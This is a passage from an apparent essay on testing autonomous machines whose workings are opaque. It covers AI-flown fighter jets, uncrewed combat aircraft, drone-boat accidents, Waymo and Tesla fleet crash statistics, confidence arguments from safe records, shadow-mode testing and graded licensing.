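Including every possible factor isn't practical either. Fiedler and colleagues say SafeOpt is hard to use with more than a few continuous factors because it checks conditions one by one from a fixed list. They offer a version for a moderate number of factors, but a camera produces far more pixel values than that.

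Testers have to give the method a safe starting point. Sui and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without any assumptions, because nobody would know which setting to try first. A doctor can begin with a therapy that patients already tolerate. For a black-box vehicle, the first safe set has to come from precautions that limit the harm it can do, such as an empty field, a speed limiter or a person who can take the controls. As testers loosen these precautions, they have to rely more on the vehicle having done no harm so far.

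### Learned software in a fighter jet

The best-known trial of this kind used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software could fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to know whether machine-learning software could handle a dogfight, or close-range air combat. In 2020, the winning program in a DARPA competition beat an experienced pilot in a simulator.

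DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first real flights, in December 2022. The software fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons while a safety pilot sat on board. The team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulation. DARPA skipped a planned intermediate phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. It credits the X-62A for this, and a safety pilot makes a larger step easier to justify.

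The project had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). By then the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres before letting the aircraft approach each other nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart, which gives a safety pilot very little time to react. The pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

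Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company tested its dogfighting software. Before live flight, the software had to win more than 90 per cent of its offensive matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. In the air, the rules for breaking off included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet. The pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively to take a gunshot, a problem the engineers had not noticed despite running millions of simulated dogfights a day. The pilots suggested limiting the AI's approach speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers built this limit into the training, and the company says that precision and safety improved at once.

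The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. According to Aerospace America, they often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the jet was taxiing or in the air, and they also swapped one developer's AI for another's during flights. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI every day.

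The team could work this fast because the evidence of safety didn't depend on the AI. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip" system with letting the team revise the AI and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Every flight had the trip system and the pilots, even though the AI kept changing.

For the same reason, the flights are weak evidence about any particular version of the AI. Even if all 21 had been dogfights with identical software, the 3/n rule would show only that pilots need to take over in fewer than about 1 flight in 7. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A does not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore tested the software's manoeuvring but did little to test how it would recognise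 an enemy.

The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that engineers testing software for dodging missiles debugged it and sent updates to the jet within hours.

### Combat aircraft without a safety pilot

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. They are uncrewed, so nobody on board can take over. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025, according to Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026).

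Testers added weapons to the YFQ-44A gradually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The aircraft first carried inert weapons so that the team could check its handling. The team then confirmed in a simulated environment that the aircraft correctly carried out an operator's commands to the weapon. In July 2026, the aircraft fired an inert missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data, as Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) explains.

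Because a human still oversaw the release of the weapon, these steps produced evidence about the airframe, the data link and the missile, which engineers understand fairly well, but little about whether software could be trusted to choose a target. Companies have been developing the software for flying missions at the same time. On one flight, the YFQ-44A ran Shield AI's program and Anduril's own, one after the other, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*.

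On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A drone crashed shortly after take-off, without injuring anyone. General Atomics said the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The company changed the software, and the type flew again after about a month. The officer in charge said the episode supported the Air Force's choice to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk".

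Aviation Today (2026) cautions that developers can fail fast and try again only if they have aircraft left to fly, so a crash can stall a program with only a few expensive prototypes. In this case, the Air Force carried on with the other company's aircraft in the same week.

Not all the steps have been slow. Air Force Materiel Command dates the production contracts to 17 June 2026, ten weeks after the crash and about a month before the first missile firing. The Air Force also opened a competition among six vendors for mission software, so testers will have many more versions to check.

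### Accidents with drone boats

The US Navy had two accidents in 2025 while testing autonomous boats. In July, a software glitch left one boat stalled off California and another ran into it, according to a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed. A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another autonomous vessel when it suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical care.

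A source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with one of those suppliers, L3Harris, according to the same report in Dawn (2025).

The towing accident would have been difficult to prevent by taking smaller steps. Testers who raise a boat's permitted speed gradually are thinking about how it behaves on a run, and they would probably assume that a boat under tow is already safe.

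### Testing the same thing again

Each round takes time on a range, and developers may change the software before the round is over. New software means a new f in the formula, so testers can't assume that the old margins still hold, especially after developers retrain a neural network.

Whitt and Bounker estimate that repeating a set of convoy tests costs $168,000 on the track, equal to two weeks of track costs, and $1,050 in simulation. A team that retrained its trucks and repeated the live tests every month would spend about $2 million and 24 weeks on the track each year. Most teams would presumably repeat the simulated tests after each change and save the live ones for major versions. This is cheaper, but they have to trust a simulation that they have checked only against the older software.

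Testing in small steps also causes delay. If each round takes six weeks, including paperwork, twenty rounds take more than two years. The Department of Defense admits that its process is complex and needs a lot of staff, equipment and data. It expects to recover the cost by avoiding redundant full-scale tests and late repairs, but doesn't give figures.

If testers of an uncrewed machine have a good override, they can avoid some of this delay, as the X-62A team did. They can update the software without redoing the safety argument, but they still have to find out whether the new version does its job well.

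### Many small risks in place of one large one

The cycle gets testers past the catch-22, because they can start with a rough simulation and a trial in which the machine can't do much damage. But each time they release a black box more widely, they are guessing that it will behave in the new conditions much as it did in the old ones. The cycle spreads the risk over many guesses, and the total can be substantial. If each of twenty releases carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, and the chances are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one serious accident.

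Testing in small, slow steps is often still worthwhile. A mistake at walking pace does less harm than one at full speed, and if the safety margin shrinks gradually, testers can notice and stop. They lose this warning when the machine depends on something nobody has listed, and by the twentieth release the machine is moving faster and closer to people.

Testers can reduce this danger by taking the truck to twenty different places while it is still slow, instead of first raising its speed on one familiar track. Some of those places should differ in ways nobody expects to matter. If the truck fails to notice a ditch at 2 m/s, an override has plenty of time to stop it.

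## Testing with a large fleet on public roads

Testers can speed up live testing by running many machines at once. A thousand cars each driving an hour a day gather as much experience in one day as a single car would in almost three years. If the cars carry paying passengers, the passengers choose the routes, so the fleet also encounters situations that no tester thought of. Porter and colleagues mention this approach only in their footnote about self-driving cars on highways, but it has since produced the best evidence available about a black box in everyday use.

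### How far is far enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the average for US roads in 2013. The calculation is the 3/n rule worked backwards. Each mile counts as a trial, F is the chance of a death in any one mile, and n is the number of miles without a death that testers need for 95 per cent confidence:

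(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F).

With F = 0.0000000109, this gives about 2.996/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The distance is so long because deaths are rare. Injuries and crashes are more common, so testers need far fewer miles to measure them. Testers also need more miles if they want a precise estimate, or want to show that the cars are better than people:

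| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A lower rate than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

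For example, testers need about 96 deaths for that precision, and they would expect that many over the 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet really was 20 per cent safer, testers would have only an 80 per cent chance of proving it, even after 11 billion miles.

By 2016, no fleet had driven close to these distances. Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before the public started using them.

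Their timescales depend on the size of the fleet, though. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion among safety engineers, one participant asks why they assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses the example of New York's 13,437 taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured somebody. To show that it was at least as safe, a driverless fleet would need to drive 401 million miles without such a crash, which would take a fleet the size of New York's about five months.

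### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week in the spring, so it probably passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo's fleet has not necessarily passed Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires a record with no deaths, whoever caused them. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one death, a fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 578 million. The national death rate also includes deaths on motorways, on country roads and on motorcycles, so it isn't a very good comparison for taxis that mostly drive in cities.

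The evidence on less serious crashes is much stronger. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The main difficulty is that companies must report even trivial bumps by automated cars to the government, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They left out incidents on private land and those in which a human was driving.

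This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues compared them with police records of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by human drivers' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Somebody injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
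| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often overall than human drivers, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But the intervals for pedestrians and cyclists both include 1, which would mean equal crash rates, so these results are compatible with Waymo being either safer or more dangerous than human drivers for those groups.

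The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but this is very weak evidence that the fleet has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would still have a one in three chance of having none.

More driving has since helped with some of the other gaps. Waymo reports that by March 2026, after 220.6 million miles, its cars had been in 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 56 expected for human drivers over the same distance. For pedestrians, the figures were 6 and 81. Three crashes had caused serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected. Head-on crashes that set off an airbag were still too rare to judge, with 8 recorded and 11 expected. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so these figures don't show whether its cars kill fewer people.

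Earlier studies had similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports a peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues, who found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

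### Choosing the human drivers to compare with

The size of the benefit depends on the benchmark. In the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 7.25. Unlike the IIHS researchers, Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make human drivers look nearly six times as dangerous, and an outsider can't easily check how much of that increase is justified. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is lower than either benchmark, by 76 per cent in the IIHS study and 90 per cent in its own.

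Injury figures also overstate how well an empty taxi drives, because its crashes put fewer people at risk. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. The rate of all crashes is a better measure of how well the software drives.

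Researchers can't make the same comparison for most other companies, which publish little or no mileage, so Teoh and colleagues had to leave them out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports. But this method doesn't measure how often vehicles crash, so a company with an ordinary mix could still have far too many crashes.

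Tesla has far more cars on the road than Waymo, and it publishes crash figures. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot software, compared with a US average of about one every 702,000 miles. Critics point out that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent, and that Teslas are newer than the average car. The figures also include the effect of a human supervisor, who can prevent a crash by taking the wheel in time when the software makes a mistake, so they don't show how often the cars would crash without a driver.

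Such a fleet can still reveal faults. Mobility Engineering's *Adapting U.S. Army Acquisition to Ensure the Reliability and Safety* (2023) describes a recall of over 300,000 Teslas whose software might go straight from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely at a stop sign. But Tesla had already put the software in all of those cars.

### School buses, and roads the fleet never uses

A large fleet partly avoids the catch-22. Testers can measure how often the software crashes in Phoenix without knowing what it relies on, because the cars meet kerbs, shadows and odd vehicles about as often as they will in future. The measurement applies to Phoenix and places like it. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. If the software found the edge of the road by a rise in the ground, 271 million miles on roads with kerbs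 might not reveal this reliance. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey accordingly called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

An excellent average can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were flashing. Waymo said it had corrected the software in all affected vehicles by November 2025, and it issued a formal recall in December. But most of the incidents happened after the correction, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). In November 2026, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the correction was adequate.

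The fleet revealed a fault that testers might not have thought to look for, and showed that the remedy hadn't fully worked, but only after the cars had passed many real school buses. A small test programme might have missed both problems.

Koopman and Wagner recommend deliberately feeding the software corrupted data to find rare faults. They have tried this on robots, using damaged lidar readings, impossible numbers and clocks that ran backwards. They say it commonly finds defects that extensive field testing missed. It can be done in a laboratory, without putting the public at risk.

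### Millions of miles on old software

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software, but the 3/n rule applies to only one version at a time. If a company drives four million miles a week and changes its software every month, each version gets about 17 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the 3/n rule shows only that the version kills fewer than about 17 people per 100 million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate.

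If an update made Waymo's cars have injury crashes as often as human drivers do, the company would know within weeks. In 17 million miles, a month's driving for the fleet, the cars would have about 12 injury crashes at their current rate, and human drivers would have about 68 by Waymo's benchmark.

Companies can reasonably treat miles driven on earlier software versions as partly relevant, since most updates change only part of the software, but how much weight to give those miles is a matter of judgement.

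### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that companies shouldn't remove the human driver to find out whether a car is safe. Until the company has driven enough miles, it doesn't have proof that the car is safe. If the car turns out to be dangerous, people on the road will have been hurt during the testing.

A company might answer that it will start with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Koopman argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Consider two cars, one with the same death rate as human drivers and the other ten times as dangerous. Their chances of a clean record are as follows:

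| Miles driven | Chance of no deaths, as safe as a human | Chance of no deaths, ten times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99% | 90% |
| 10 million | 90% | 34% |
| 30 million | 72% | 4% |

After a million miles, both cars will probably have had no fatal crashes, so the company will have learned almost nothing that would justify expanding to ten million. By 30 million miles the difference is fairly clear, but the dangerous car would have killed about three people on average. Spreading those miles over several years gives the company more time to react but doesn't change the number of deaths per mile.

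In practice, companies get earlier warnings than this. A car that kills people at ten times the human rate would probably also have many minor crashes, and 1.6 million miles is enough to detect those. Developers can also learn from near misses. But software that is very good at avoiding minor crashes can still have a rare, lethal fault.

### Confidence from a clean record

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini defend a more modest version of gradual deployment in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021). They agree that nobody can prove a car has a very low accident rate before it is in extensive use. But a company deciding whether to run its cars for another month only needs to be confident about that month, and they show mathematically that safe operation so far can provide some of that confidence.

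As a simple example, suppose that before the car drives anywhere, engineers have good grounds to be 90 per cent confident that it has no fault that could cause a fatal accident in the planned conditions. They have no idea how dangerous the car is if it does have such a fault. The car then drives n miles safely, and they want to know its chance of driving another m miles safely.

Let θ be their initial confidence, and let x be the chance that a faulty car would have got through the first n miles. The chance of getting through the next m miles is then

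[θ + (1 − θ) × x^(1 + m/n)] / [θ + (1 − θ) × x].

The engineers don't know x, so they use whichever value gives the lowest answer. With θ = 0.9, the results are:

| Next stretch of driving | Lowest chance of no fatal accident |
|---|---|
| The very first miles | 90% |
| A tenth as long as the record so far | 99.6% |
| As long as the record so far | 97.4% |
| Ten times as long | 92.7% |

By comparison, Littlewood and Strigini's tester, who started with no prior opinion, had only an even chance of seeing a clean record continue for as long again. Most of the difference comes from the initial confidence. The table also supports expanding in small steps, because the guarantee is much stronger for short stretches than for long ones.

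For this to work, the initial confidence must come from evidence, such as an analysis of the design or tests with a safety driver. The software must stay the same, or engineers must have good reason to believe that an update made it no worse. The next miles must also resemble the earlier ones, so the company can't use its record in Phoenix to justify driving on a mountain road.

Koopman is sceptical of arguments that a system is "probably perfect", and his doubts are more serious for a black box, because engineers who can't tell how a car decides have little basis for being 90 per cent sure that it has no deadly fault. If only 50 per cent confidence is justified, the guarantee for doubling the record falls from 97.4 to about 83 per cent. Even if 90 per cent is justified, the case for the first miles depends entirely on that initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues give a good reason to expand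 slowly once a car has a record, but their argument can't supply the evidence a company needs before it first removes the driver.

### A distracted driver and a car that pulled over

Companies don't rely on statistics alone to protect people. They also use safeguards, and two well-known accidents involved the failure of different ones.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main safeguard was the person in the driver's seat, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Several explanations that Sparrow and colleagues had listed soon after the crash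 therefore turned out to be partly right.

Supervising a car that almost always drives well is dull, and people are bad at staying alert for hours in case something happens. As the software improves, the supervisor has less to do and may become less dependable.

The Cruise car that injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 had no supervisor on board. A human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked hard but still struck her. It then misclassified the collision and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

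Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response. Koopman and Wagner had argued in 2016 that engineers could make such a manoeuvre fairly simple and reliable because it lasts only a few seconds. They also listed stopping in the lane, which would have been much better in this case. A safeguard of this kind still needs enough information about the situation to choose between the two.

Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Neither crash shows how safe the cars were on average. Cruise's cars were in 41 driverless crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, but the IIHS researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate because they lacked comparable mileage data.

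### Who pays for the evidence

Passengers choose to get into a driverless taxi, but pedestrians crossing in front of it haven't chosen to take part in the test, and may not know that the company is still gathering evidence about the taxi's safety. Federal investigators are examining a case in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Elected officials can consent on the public's behalf by issuing permits, but they have to do so before that evidence exists.

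Waymo estimates that its cars prevent a serious-injury crash about every eight days. If that is right, delaying their deployment would also have led to serious injuries. But nobody could have known this when the first cars went out without drivers, and a less careful company could have given the public the same hope of fewer crashes.

Testing with a large fleet is also expensive. At an assumed $100,000 per vehicle, the 2,895 Waymos in the school bus investigation would have cost about $290 million, not including depots, maps or staff. Fares cover some of the cost of a taxi fleet, but an army testing an experimental gun turret has no such income.

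### Armies with a million drones

Porter and colleagues wrote that fleets were "not really an option for military systems". That is still mostly true for large, expensive machines. An army running 500 driverless trucks for 10,000 miles a year each would take 55 years to reach 275 million miles. The Army analysts also warned in Mobility Engineering in 2023 that autonomous vehicles were arriving when the Army's acquisition process allowed only limited testing.

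Armies that use small drones by the million, however, now have enough machines for fleet testing. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, and the US Army said that year that it hoped to buy at least a million within two or three years. Ukraine has also invited foreign companies to send new weapons for its soldiers to try at the front.

Many of these flights provide little evidence about autonomy because a person steers the drone by video, but according to a June 2026 Slashdot headline, fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. If 10,000 autonomous attacks included no strike on the wrong target, the 3/n rule would put the error rate below about 3 in 10,000, a bound that no test range could establish.

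The difficulty is knowing what the drones hit. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, confirms 400 hits on enemy vehicles and loses contact with the other 600. Jamming may have brought most of them down, but some may have struck a farmhouse or the army's own troops. The share that hit the wrong target could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Road safety researchers have police reports, insurance claims and detailed sensor recordings of each crash, but an attack drone usually destroys its own recorder. The people who could describe what happened may be dead or on the other side of the front line.

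Wartime use is therefore a much better measure of how often a drone completes its mission than of how often it makes a terrible mistake. Even the success rate may not last, because the enemy learns to jam or deceive the drone, whereas other road users don't try to deceive a self-driving taxi. A drone that performs well over open fields in Ukraine could also behave quite differently in a crowded city.

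Testing an unproven drone in combat endangers nearby civilians, the army's own soldiers, and enemy soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A commander whose troops are already dying may reasonably decide that the drone is less dangerous to them than having no drone, but that judgement only concerns the commander's own side. The civilians, unlike the voters of San Francisco, have no say in whether the test is permitted.

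## Fielding low-risk tasks while recording riskier decisions

An army can also use a machine without letting it do the dangerous part of its job. Hospitals do much the same with newly qualified doctors. Porter and colleagues recommend this approach for machines that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly.

Porter and colleagues give the example of a robot meant to replace a neurosurgeon. It would have to diagnose patients, plan operations and carry them out, and a mistake at any stage could be fatal. A simulation of brain surgery would need extremely accurate physics, because millimetres matter, and would have to reproduce how brains, blood vessels and diseases vary between patients. The researchers think it would be extremely difficult to validate such a simulation well enough to replace live tests. Hospitals face a very similar problem when they train human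 neurosurgeons.

### From trainee doctors to machines

A trainee doctor starts with low-risk tasks while an experienced doctor watches, ready to step in. The supervisor doesn't hand over the riskier tasks yet, but may ask what the trainee would do next. For a machine, the process would go like this:

1. The developer trains the machine in all its skills, including the dangerous ones, and testers give it an initial test.
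2. Testers pick the least risky task that would still be useful and test it formally. An official approves the machine for that task only, under supervision.
3. While the machine does this task for real, it also makes shadow decisions about the riskier ones, recording what it would have done without doing it.
4. Reviewers judge whether those decisions were good.
5. If they were, the official allows the next task under supervision, or reduces the supervision of tasks already approved. The cycle then repeats.

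Armed forces often field a basic machine and develop more features later. With this approach, the machine needs its riskier capabilities from the start, or there would be no shadow decisions to record. It also needs built-in recording equipment. Unlike a trainee doctor, it doesn't have to learn on the job, so developers can freeze its software while they collect evidence.

### A combat aircraft that only does reconnaissance

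Porter and colleagues apply this to an autonomous fighter that can do several jobs. An official first approves it for reconnaissance only. On these missions, it records when it would have attacked enemy equipment electronically, for example by jamming a radar. If reviewers are satisfied, the official lets it make such attacks, but a person must approve each one. Later, it might be allowed to attack without approval.

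Nobody has to simulate the surroundings on a real mission, and at first the official only has to accept the risk of a reconnaissance flight. The aircraft could still crash into a village, so the first approval depends on other evidence, such as tests of an override. The official can prevent the aircraft from acting on its shadow decisions by disconnecting the jammer and leaving the missiles at the base.

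The evidence may accumulate slowly. By the 3/n rule, reviewers need about 300 shadow decisions without a serious mistake to conclude that the aircraft makes such mistakes in at most about 1% of its decisions. If each aircraft has an opportunity to jam something on one flight in ten, and the air force flies twelve of them twice a week, collecting 300 decisions will take nearly two and a half years.

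In peacetime there may be no enemy radars to find, so the aircraft would have to practise in exercises where friendly forces play the enemy. If it ignores a friendly F-35 playing the enemy, reviewers can't tell whether it missed the threat or correctly recognised a friend. Porter and colleagues suggest teaching machines to pretend. In modular software, testers can change the label "F-35" to that of an enemy fighter before it reaches the module that chooses what to do. They can't reliably do this in a single large neural network, because nobody knows exactly how the network represents an F-35.

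### Licences that grow and shrink

Four years earlier, another team at the Institute for Defense Analyses had proposed something similar, based on driving licences. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) suggests licensing a machine for particular missions in particular conditions. A licence means that there is enough evidence for a stated use, not that anyone has proved the machine safe.

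Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, and these errors matter most near trees and buildings. Its first licence might therefore cover light winds over flat land. Later licences would add either stronger winds or obstacles, and only the last would allow both together. The army can start using the drone as soon as it can do something useful within its limits, and its record in the field becomes evidence for a wider licence.

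The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes a third version, task-based certification. Testers break a mission into smaller tasks, score the machine on each in realistic scenarios, and withhold certification for tasks where they don't yet trust it enough. The department warns that good scenarios take time and money to develop, and that scoring complex decisions can be subjective.

| Scheme | What limits the permission | Evidence for widening it |
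|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues' graded autonomy | The task and the amount of supervision | Shadow decisions and supervised work |
| Tate and colleagues' licences | The mission, the conditions and how people operate the machine | Analysis of the design, tests and records from the field |
| The Department of Defense's task-based certification | The task | Scores in realistic scenarios |

The schemes can be combined. An aircraft could be licensed for reconnaissance in good weather while only recording what it would do about jamming. Tate and colleagues pay the most attention to conditions, which matter a great deal for a black box. But their list, like any list of test conditions, can leave out something that nobody knows the machine relies on.

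When a licence is divided by type of road, officials can also respond to a fault by restricting where the cars may drive instead of taking every car out of service. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways in November 2026, but only after some of them had driven into a stretch closed for construction.

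### Shadow mode in customers' cars

Porter and colleagues cite Tesla as a partial precedent. According to Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’*, the company announced in 2016 that its cars would log when Autopilot would have acted, without letting it act, so that Tesla could compare those hypothetical actions with what happened. Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019) reports that by 2019 Tesla was collecting data from 425,000 customers' cars.

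The precedent is only partial because a person is usually driving, rather than a machine already approved for an easier task. Templeton (2019), in *Tesla's simulator is not that important to them, they say*, adds that Tesla could test new software like this "mainly in an instantaneous way". The company could see what the software would do at a given moment, but not how a whole drive would have gone.

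A large shadow fleet could safely reveal the flaw in the car that finds the edge of the road by a rise in the ground. Sooner or later, a customer will drive along a mountain road with a drop at the side. When the driver follows a bend where the software would have gone straight, the company receives a record of the disagreement, even if nobody had thought to test the car near cliffs.

It is less clear how much weight regulators give shadow decisions. Tesla's *Article 39*, which presents the company's evidence for European approval of its supervised driving software, lists eight studies, none of them about shadow decisions. The studies draw on nearly 2 billion miles of supervised driving in 2025, test drives by engineers, and fixed routes in six European cities. Researchers still use shadow mode on a smaller scale. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a real car drove at up to 15 km/h while software that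 estimates risk ran in shadow mode, but only as a diagnostic tool.

### Mistakes that never add up

A shadow decision has no consequences, so the machine never encounters the results of its own mistakes. Suppose a car's software steers two centimetres too far to the right every tenth of a second. In shadow mode, a human driver keeps the car in the middle of its lane, so the software starts each decision from a good position and is only two centimetres off. Reviewers might well consider that error acceptable, but if the software were driving, the car would be a metre off course after five seconds.

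*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) tries to recover some of the missing consequences. A virtual car drives in parallel with the real one and receives its sensor data. When the two cars separate, a program recalculates the positions of surrounding objects relative to the virtual car. This works only for a limited time, after which the virtual car must start again.

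The real and virtual cars can separate quickly. If the real car keeps a steady speed and the virtual one brakes gently at 2 m/s², they are 1 metre apart after one second, 9 metres after three and 25 metres after five. By then, the real car's sensors may have passed a pedestrian who would still be in front of the virtual car. Other drivers are also reacting to the real car. If it had braked, a van behind it might have braked too, or hit it, and recalculating the cars' positions can't show which would have happened.

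Reviewers can instead start a simulation from the recorded moment and let the machine's decision play out. The simulation only has to be realistic for a few seconds and close to the recorded route, which is much easier than simulating a whole war. But it still has to predict how everyone else would have responded, and *XMind* (2026) cites recent work on how hard it is to estimate the effects of an action that wasn't taken.

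Reviewers can judge some shadow decisions without seeing their consequences. If the fighter labels a truck as a missile launcher, for example, they can check whether the label is right. But if it decides to jam a radar, the record doesn't show whether the operators would have switched the radar off, moved it or fired at the aircraft. Shadow decisions are therefore a good test of target recognition but a poor test of dogfighting, where each move depends on the opponent's reply to the last one.

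### Marking the answers

Reviewers also need a standard of correct behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. It needs an "answer key", a "grader" and a "score". Tate and colleagues point out that judging a result in hindsight is often easier than saying beforehand what the machine should do. For example, choosing a path through rough ground is hard, but anyone can see that getting stuck is bad.

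Reviewers can't judge a shadow decision by whether the vehicle gets stuck, because the vehicle never takes the path. They have to know what a good choice would have been, or ask experts, who may disagree. The Department of Defense suggests comparing machines with the standards human operators must meet, but those standards may not exist for a new kind of task.

Tesla's comparison with the human driver is an easy substitute, but it can mislead. When the driver and the software disagree, the driver may be the one making the mistake, and when both overlook a cyclist, the comparison shows no disagreement. A supervising doctor can examine the patient, but reviewers who see only what the fighter's own sensors recorded may need a second aircraft or a later inspection to find out what was on the ground.

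### Whether one skill predicts the next

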